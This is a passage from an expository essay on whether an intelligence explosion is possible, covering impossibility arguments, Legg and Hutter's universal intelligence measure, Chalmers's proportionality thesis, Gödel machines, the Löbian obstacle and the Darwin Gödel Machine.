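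Mathematicians have also defined machines above this level. An infinite-time Turing machine, for example, which nobody has built, can complete infinitely many steps and then continue. It could solve the halting problem by running a program for infinitely many steps and then checking whether the program ever stopped.

As Chalmers summarises it, Bringsjord's main argument is that machines at the Turing level can never create machines above it, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. The limit on creation is real in one sense, because when a program writes and runs a second program, the two together are one longer computation at the Turing level. A secondary argument is that humans are above the Turing level while AI is confined to it, so AI can never even match us. Chalmers makes four replies.

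His first reply is that mice and Einstein may share one computational class, so class does not determine intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that human intelligence is near the maximum possible at the Turing level.

This reply refutes the main argument, which works only if superintelligence has to be above the Turing level. As a further example, a table of every question that anyone will ask a machine in the next thousand years, with the best possible answer to each, would be finite, so a Turing machine could store it and outperform every human at answering those questions. Nobody could compile the table, but it is mathematically possible, which shows that computability theory sets no limit on performance over a finite number of tasks.

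The second reply is that the theorem uses a narrow sense of "create", covering only what a machine can make from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an AI might build a device that uses them. For example, no program can generate a truly random sequence by itself, but a computer could get one by directing a robot to connect a Geiger counter to a radioactive source. This exposes a gap in Bringsjord's argument, although it doesn't show that nature contains any process that could solve the halting problem.

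Chalmers's third reply is that there is little reason to place humans above the Turing level. Bringsjord has elsewhere relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The argument is that mathematicians can see such truths and machines cannot. Chalmers thinks that arguments of this kind fail, but even if they do, humans could still be above the Turing level.

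In another commentary in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the writer Michael Anissimov tries to go further by citing the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. But this settles the matter only if thinking is algorithmic, which Anissimov assumes and Bringsjord denies.

The fourth reply is that even if humans are above the Turing level, AI need not be confined to it. Our brains' abilities would then come from some natural process that is not computation, and engineers might use the same process. This defeats the secondary argument as a proof, since Bringsjord gives no reason why only brains could use such a process. Conventional computers might still fall short.

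### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith base a different impossibility claim on the mathematics of modelling. The second edition of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument of the first. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. They conclude that AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence is impossible. The new edition also applies the argument to large language models.

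The computer scientist William Rapaport answered the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He identifies a further premise in Landgrebe and Smith's argument, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. By his account, they think such an emulation must fail because the behaviour of a complex system depends on more than its last few states, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. They argue that even an approximate model fails because its errors grow exponentially.

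Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith assert a logical impossibility but support it only with the limits of known methods. Solving the halting problem is logically impossible because a program that solved it would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which does not rule out types that nobody has discovered yet.

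Smith's answer, in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022), is that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that scientists before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus, and that the opinion of great physicists is not a proof.

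Rapaport also denies that AI needs a perfect model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have it either. People act on incomplete models of the world, and he argues that any thinker must, because a model that left nothing out would be too complex to use.

A model can still be useful when its errors grow exponentially. If an error in a weather model starts at one part in a million and doubles every day, after about twenty days it is as large as the quantity being forecast. The model can then no longer predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon, but it can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a machine could be good at physics without being able to predict what Einstein would have said next.

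Rapaport's objections apply equally to the second edition, which gives the same two main reasons as the first. They show that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved their conclusion, but not that human-level AI is possible. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of his side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is uncomputable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

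Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the weaker claim that modelling the mind is extremely difficult. But that would be a forecast, and a related forecast of theirs has done badly. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport observes that ChatGPT arguably responds this way, although he denies that it understands what it writes. His denial matters if intelligence requires understanding, but an intelligence explosion depends on whether machines can design better machines.

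### The comparison with religion

In *Software Immortals*, also in the 2012 collection, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares the content of these beliefs with religious doctrine and calls the views of Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others "techno-supernaturalism". These writers predict that people will live on as software, and some expect future machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them. Bostrom describes a bliss beyond human imagination, much as the medieval rabbi Maimonides described the life to come. Geraci and Robinson report Geraci's earlier finding that Moravec's and Kurzweil's claims take their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

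Proudfoot's main objection is philosophical. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in a computer. Suppose that after Ann dies, someone runs two copies of her pattern on different machines. If each copy is Ann, the two copies are the same person, even if one is on Earth and the other near a distant star. If neither is Ann, she has not survived. Kurzweil admits that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but he keeps the theory. Proudfoot describes this as believing something despite perceiving it to be false, which is one traditional description of faith.

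Proudfoot's objection is strong against promises of immortality, but an intelligence explosion does not require anyone to survive as software. She says in a footnote that her diagnosis does not show the singularity hypothesis to be false. If people hope that a singularity will save them from death, that is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it isn't evidence about what machines will be able to do.

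Confidence that machines will fail can also be a matter of faith. In *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi criticises two "churches": believers in the singularity and people who are sure that there are things computers cannot do.

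## Mathematical definitions of greater-than-human intelligence

Defining "more intelligent than humans" is the most direct reply to critics who say the phrase has no definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned an informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula that gives every possible agent a score. A program is then more intelligent than humans if it scores higher than every human.

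### The universal intelligence measure

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this from the results and changes its guess.

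An agent's success in one environment is the sum of its rewards, but which of two agents does better can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by considering only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's value in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

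The measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

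Program length serves as the measure of simplicity. We first choose a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program. It plays the part of a programming language. The complexity K of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on this machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. The environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its values over all environments μ:

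Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under this definition. It excels in one environment, which has a small weight, and fails almost everywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, and Legg and Hutter consider this the right result for a measure of general intelligence.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed earlier, has the highest possible Υ because it maximises the quantity that defines Υ. It starts by assigning every computable environment a probability proportional to its weight, 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the probability of environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the rest. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

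The definition supplies an exact problem and an exact measure of success, which critics had said were missing. But nobody knows how high humans would score. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. If not, a machine could be "more intelligent than humans" by this definition without being able to do much that people care about.

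### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the game and nothing in the maze, and agent B does the reverse. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the game is 2 bits long and the shortest for the maze is 5. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| Reference machine | Weight of the game | Weight of the maze | Score of A | Score of B |
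|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Second | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031 | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.25 |

A scores eight times as high as B on the first machine and one-eighth as high as B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Changing the reference machine can shift the weights only by a limited amount, because any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first loads an interpreter. If the interpreters between two machines are at most c bits long, no environment's complexity differs by more than c bits between them, and no weight differs by more than a factor of 2^c. Even a 20-bit interpreter, however, allows a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

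Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Their argument starts with an AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine. It then defines an environment that never rewards an agent that starts with this AIXI's first action and gives full reward to any agent that starts differently. If a new reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001 on the resulting measure, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The new machine is still universal because it runs all the old programs, with about ten extra bits each, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000.

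*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence score depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. If the measure is kept fixed but AIXI is built for a badly chosen machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a reference machine for the measure that puts the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The paper concludes that the score is "entirely subjective". Hutter had earlier described AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012).

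A partial order like the one behind Good's definition avoids weights by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter also proved that this order ranks no agent above another across all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. Good's comparison therefore works only for a narrower list of activities.

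Leike and Hutter call the contrived machines in these proofs unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily others can simulate them. He showed, however, that the calculation does not converge. We could require a machine to have short interpreters to and from a standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard.

Prediction is less sensitive than action to the choice of reference machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that, for programs trained to predict, changing the reference machine changes the guarantees on average error only by constant factors, though these may be large. A predictor can learn from its mistakes because it sees what comes next whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent that never tries an action because it wrongly expects disaster doesn't discover its error.

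One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. But BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it may fall into a trap it cannot escape. Even if exploration fixes the agent, it does not change the measure of intelligence.

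Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of machine either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the average belongs to the same class of weightings that single machines produce, so we would still have to choose each machine's weight.

Agreeing on a machine doesn't settle why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler ones are more likely to be real. The mathematics does require some preference for simplicity. If infinitely many weights have a finite sum, only finitely many can exceed any given positive size, so environments with long enough programs must all have tiny weights. But this doesn't explain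 why the weight should halve with each additional bit of program length.

### From a definition to a test

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every string. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a number N. Even a huge number can be written in few bits, so we can make N far larger than the length of the second program. That program would then be a description shorter than N bits of a string whose shortest description is longer than N bits, which is a contradiction.

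Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, even though they can test for only some regularities. One could estimate an agent's intelligence score by running it in a sample of randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a test from the definition and noted that this is not straightforward.

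Any such test needs a specific reference machine, so the choice of machine also matters in practice. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that using another machine could change its scores and most of its rankings of models, especially when the programs are only tens of bits long, because an interpreter is then about as long as the programs.

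*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) deals with both problems by replacing K with Kt and using a language model as the reference machine. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike K, can be computed. The programs are instructions in ordinary language. A typical question gives a sequence such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and asks what comes next. The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The question's difficulty, in bits, depends on how low a probability the language model assigns to the wording of the rule, given the sequence, and on how many steps the model needs to apply it. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the rule.

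The examiner starts from the rule and derives the sequence, so a weak model can help set questions that much stronger models fail. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, whose success fell as the difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79). The certified questions extended about 190 bits beyond the strongest model's ability. The test is a working measure of ability that has no built-in maximum and doesn't depend on how humans perform. But it covers only finding patterns, not acting in an environment, and using a language model trained on human writing makes human ideas count as simple.

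### A score that cannot go to infinity

Υ can never exceed 1. The reference machine uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the end of each program is unambiguous. In any such code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs is at most 1. For example, the programs 0, 10 and 11 give ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, so no fourth program can be added. The weights therefore sum to at most 1, and the agent's value in each environment is also at most 1. Leike and Hutter add that every score is strictly below 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

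Υ cannot exceed 1, so a finite-time singularity in Υ is impossible. If the best human scored 0.2, no machine could score more than five times as high.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers what an upper limit on intelligence would mean for an intelligence explosion. He compares the limit to perfect play in a game. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, simple programs would soon play perfectly, and more computing power could not make them more intelligent. Go also has a perfect strategy, but Hutter doubts that even all the matter in the accessible universe could compute it, so players in a world of Go could keep improving without reaching the limit.

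Hutter gives two reasons why a ceiling on intelligence might still leave room for an explosion. First, humans may be far below the ceiling. He doubts that we are close to it but says he cannot rule that out. Second, a minute difference in score between agents near the ceiling might decide which of them gains all the power, just as a split second can decide a race. Changing the scale could also make scores that approach the ceiling grow to infinity instead, but Hutter does not think this would amount to a real explosion.

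### Speed as insiders and outsiders see it

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power grows extremely fast, from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds (insiders) living in a simulated world while ordinary humans (outsiders) watch.

If both the insiders and their simulated world run twice as fast, the only change the insiders notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If computing power goes to infinity at a finite date, the insiders live through an endless future before that date, and the outside world appears to them to slow to a halt. The outsiders would at first see the insiders speed up. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually the activity might look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data.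 Neither group would observe an intelligence explosion, so Hutter asks in what sense one would have happened.

Under the universal measure, the environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a century over every move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a second. A pure speed explosion therefore leaves every score unchanged. Speed matters when the rest of the world does not speed up too, because a faster agent can then think longer about each observation. Hutter expects the extra thinking to improve its decisions, perhaps only up to a limit set by the information available.

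Chalmers replied that both groups would probably notice more than Hutter suggests. Insiders could compare themselves with unaccelerated processes, and better algorithms would change what they could do as well as how quickly they did it. He also questioned how much the distinction matters, since a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years would be many levels beyond us, even if it did so through speed and numbers alone.

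Hutter predicts that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity. In the scenario he considers most likely, a speed explosion is inevitable but an intelligence explosion is not. Competition for computing power would make the insiders increasingly intelligent and could eventually produce a society of agents that approximate AIXI. He hoped to study such a society mathematically. The 2015 result complicates this plan, because AIXIs built for different reference machines can behave in completely different ways.

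### Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence

Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that first appeared in June 2026. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. AIXI is the theoretical end point of this scale.

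One definition of ASI compares it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI must reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, this means producing more than 200,000 person-years of work in a single year. The experts are restricted to 2010 technology because people with unlimited time and tools could match any ASI by first building one of their own. The definition also addresses the objection by Maguire and colleagues that a program might outperform every individual but not humanity as a whole, because it specifies the group that the program must outperform.

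Genewein and colleagues leave parts of their definition informal. They do not list the tasks or say how many failures "virtually all" permits. Nobody can assemble 20,000 experts for every problem, so judges would have to estimate what the group would have achieved. They use the universal measure only as a guide to what happens as the range of tasks grows, and they concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They set no score at which AGI or ASI begins, and consider exact thresholds unnecessary because intelligence on this measure forms a continuum. This is reasonable for a discussion of possible routes to ASI, but forecasters would need a stricter definition to settle a disagreement about whether ASI arrived in a given year.

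### Chalmers's argument and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers takes a different approach. He assumes that some measure of intelligence exists and sets out what else an intelligence explosion requires. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ if it is superintelligent in his human-to-mouse sense. The argument that Bringsjord and colleagues graded, now with its time limits, is:

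1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise assumes that no disaster or decision to stop intervenes. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning. Brain emulation can't be extended in this way, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

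The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that if one system is more intelligent than another by at least δ, the best system it can design is also more intelligent, by at least δ, than the best the other can design. AI₀ can design AI₁, and AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, so AI₁ can design a system, AI₂, that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning gives AI₃ and every later generation. If δ is 10 points and superintelligence lies 1,000 points above AI₁, 100 more generations are enough to reach it.

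The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, as it does when each gain is half the one before. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the next system in the sequence, which must be better than its creator by at least δ. Steps of a fixed minimum size eventually pass any finite level.

This answer keeps the argument valid, but it does not show that the gains won't shrink. If they do, as in McDermott's objection, at some point no system can create a successor that counts, and one of the argument's premises, the proportionality thesis, is false. Chalmers accepts that one can question the thesis, and thinks the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on it.

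Chalmers gives thin evidence for this thesis. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. But the thesis concerns the intelligence of the thing designed, and the first computers were not more intelligent than Turing. The example shows that small differences between designers can greatly affect what they design, but it doesn't show that each designer can produce a better designer.

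Whether the thesis holds also depends on how we measure intelligence. It must eventually fail on the universal measure, because scores stay below 1. With δ = 0.01, there is room for fewer than 100 steps. Chalmers allows for such limits. He needs the thesis to hold only for a certain class of systems and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times the human level, as he suggests at one point, it can exist on the universal measure only if humans score below 0.01, and nobody knows whether they do.

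### An explosion without a general measure

Chalmers avoids this problem in a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself and a capacity H that people care about. In his formal statement, G′(x) is the highest level of G that a system x can build into another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can build a system with more G than we have and if, whenever one later system has more G than another, the first system's G′ is higher than the other's by at least the same ratio.

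Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 150. That system has 1.5 times our G, so its G′ is at least 1.5 times our G′ of 150, or 225. The gains compound over later generations, as in the earlier example with steps of 10%.

The link between G and H can be much weaker. Chalmers requires only that H passes any given level once G is high enough. This is enough to prove that H has no ceiling if G has none, but H might grow very slowly. If H gained one point each time G grew tenfold, and each generation had 10% more G than the last, H would take about 24 generations to gain one point. For example, if G were programming skill and H the ability to cure diseases, programming skill would grow exponentially while medicine improved at a steady pace, unless the generations became shorter.

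## Formal models of programs that rewrite themselves

AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure, so it cannot improve, and no computer can run it. An intelligence explosion would have to start from an ordinary program that produces a better one. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber defined such a program exactly. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

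### One cycle of a Gödel machine

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One acts in the world, for example by steering a robot, and may do so badly. The other searches for proofs, using axioms the designer wrote into the program. These axioms describe the machine's initial code, how each instruction changes the computer's memory, how the environment may respond to the machine's actions, and which inputs count as rewards. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity; programmers have long written short programs that print their own text by storing a template and filling it with a copy of that template.

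Another axiom defines the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. A rewrite must therefore gain more reward than the machine loses while installing it. Suppose the machine earns 1 unit per step and finds a rewrite that takes 100 steps to install, earns nothing during that time, and then doubles the reward per step. With 1,000 steps left, the machine would earn 1,800 units with the rewrite and 1,000 without it. With 150 steps left, it would earn 100 with the rewrite and 150 without it, so it should not install the rewrite.

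The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. If each extra bit of length halves a program's share, a 10-bit program gets one step in the tenth round and twice as many in each round after that, reaching 1,024 in the twentieth. The programs can add only axioms, valid inferences and facts read from the machine's own memory, so they cannot introduce an invalid step.

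The search ends when it finds a proof that switching to a particular new program at a stated time has higher utility than letting the current program, including the search, continue. Schmidhuber calls the proven statement a target theorem. At the stated time, the machine hands control to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Some target theorems are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the rewrite doubles the speed of a routine inside the proof searcher. The machine can prove that the rewrite is worth the brief interruption without calculating the utility of making it or of leaving the code unchanged.

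### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be written formally, every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal". He means that making the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The proof is short because the option of waiting includes every rewrite that the search might find later.

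Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that adds 5 units of utility, but would soon find another that adds 8, and making the first would rule out the second. Switching now is then worse than waiting. If the axioms are true, there is no proof that switching now is better, so the machine keeps searching. It cannot get stuck with a small improvement just because it found that one first.

The guarantee is weaker than "optimal" suggests. It compares a rewrite only with what the existing proof searcher would go on to find, not with the best possible program. It also holds for a machine that never finds a target theorem and so never changes. For the rewrites to help, the axioms must be true as well as consistent. Axioms stating that a robot's battery lasts ten hours when it lasts two may be consistent, but a rewrite based on them could leave the robot stranded.

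### Improvements that have no proof

Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, worked out how much this excludes. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is a procedure that always reaches a decision to accept or reject a proposed update. They proved that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else, and they checked a version of the proof in Lean.

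The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Suppose the current program scores 0 and the proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0, so accepting it was a mistake. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. A gate that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time cannot exist either.

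A Gödel machine with true axioms never accepts a bad update, so its only errors are missed improvements. There are infinitely many of these, and some look trivial. Suppose the current program will run forever without answering, and the replacement prints 1. To approve the replacement, the machine must prove that the current program will never answer. For infinitely many programs of this kind, no such proof exists.

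These results concern the worst case and do not show that a Gödel machine would miss the most important improvements. Schmidhuber argued that theorems about infinite collections of cases mean little for a machine that will encounter only finitely many events in its lifetime.

The more serious obstacle is practical, because nobody has axioms that describe how a language model will behave on the tasks users bring. For example, an extra testing tool might help a coding program, or it might confuse the program's language model if that model was trained with a different tool. Proving either would require such axioms.

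Narrower guarantees are more realistic. It is much easier, for example, to prove that a rewrite never deletes a user's files than to prove that it raises expected reward. The computer scientist Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that advances in verification and language models make it worth requiring programs to attach proofs to the changes they make to themselves.

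### Why a program has trouble trusting its successor

Suppose a program takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, and it must decide whether to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It could justify building the successor if it could prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this.

Löb's theorem applies to any system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", it can also prove X. A system that could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would therefore also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states that certifying all of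 a system's reasoning requires a substantially stronger theory.

The program can thus trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove the same thing. But the reason to build a more capable successor is that it will find good actions its maker never considered. The program could instead give the successor weaker axioms, which it can prove sound from its own stronger ones. Each generation would then have weaker axioms than the last, and a program whose axioms can be weakened only ten times could approve only ten generations. Despite the theorem, a Gödel machine can still adopt a faster routine, because it can prove directly what the routine does.

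Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper. Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered them only a partial solution.

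MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a report from the same year in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended this work. They asked how an agent can reason reliably about later versions of itself that are far more intelligent, and whose exact actions it therefore cannot predict. They called such reasoning Vingean reflection, and it is possible in some cases. For example, the programmers of a strong chess program expect it to beat them even though they cannot predict its moves.

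Another approach uses probabilities. An agent that acts on expected utility does not need to be certain that its successor's conclusions are true. It can build the successor if it is 99% confident in them and the stakes justify the risk. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents, but he did not show that they would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. These results concern whether agents keep their properties over time, so they are more relevant to the safety of self-improvement than to its speed.

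### Wang's finite search

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) defines a self-improving system without reference to proof. It starts with a finite set of programs, ranked by a score, in which each program produces others from the set with fixed probabilities. Whenever the current program produces one with a better score, the new program replaces it.

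Wang's score is the average number of steps a program needs to reach the best program in the set, so a lower score is better. The number of steps depends on which replacements the system accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids this circularity by scoring the programs in order, starting from the best.

He gives an example with four programs, of which program 1 is the best. Program 2 produces program 1 three times out of four, so it takes 1⅓ steps on average to reach it. Program 3 produces each of the four equally often. It would take 4 steps on average to produce program 1 directly, but switching to program 2 whenever that appears first cuts the average to 2⅔. Program 4 never produces program 1, but it often produces program 2 and so reaches program 1 in about 3.1 steps on average, which shows that a program can be valuable for the programs it leads to.

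Wang then simulated random sets of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The starting program picked at random from the whole set, and every other program picked from a random group of 10 to 100. Each doubling of the set added roughly the same number of steps, so the number of steps grew with the logarithm of the set's size. Picking blindly from a million programs would take about a million attempts on average.

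As Wang points out, the simulated system had a large advantage because it knew every program's score in advance. Computing those scores took longer than checking every program to find the best one. His result shows that self-improvement can be fast when a system can tell which programs will lead to good ones, but not how a system could find this out with little computation.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

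Most recent systems test their rewrites instead of trying to prove anything about them. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) had already proposed a system that keeps the best version available and discards poor ones based on experience. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. The agents rewrote this code but did not change the model.

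The machine keeps an archive of agents, which begins with a single simple one. Each round has four steps:

1. The machine picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and goes on to larger sets if it does well.
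4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The new code also improved the scores of models that weren't used in the run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the original code and 59.5% with the new code.

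The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. The system kept these weaker agents with no guarantee that their descendants would do better, and a version that kept only the latest working agent did worse. A Gödel machine can also make a change that temporarily lowers its performance, but only if it first proves that later gains will outweigh the loss.

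Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at rewriting itself, and their test measures self-improvement only to the extent that this is true. The assumption is plausible because self-rewriting is a coding task. But the agents could not change the language model or the procedure for choosing parents, and a single run took about two weeks.

### Successors up to late 2026

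The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later design, chooses parents by the success of their descendants. It would favour an agent that scores 40% but whose descendants score 55% over one that scores 50% but whose descendants score 48%. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system given the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The real system has to estimate the value from the descendants observed so far. Wang's simulation has the same gap, since its scores were also known in advance.

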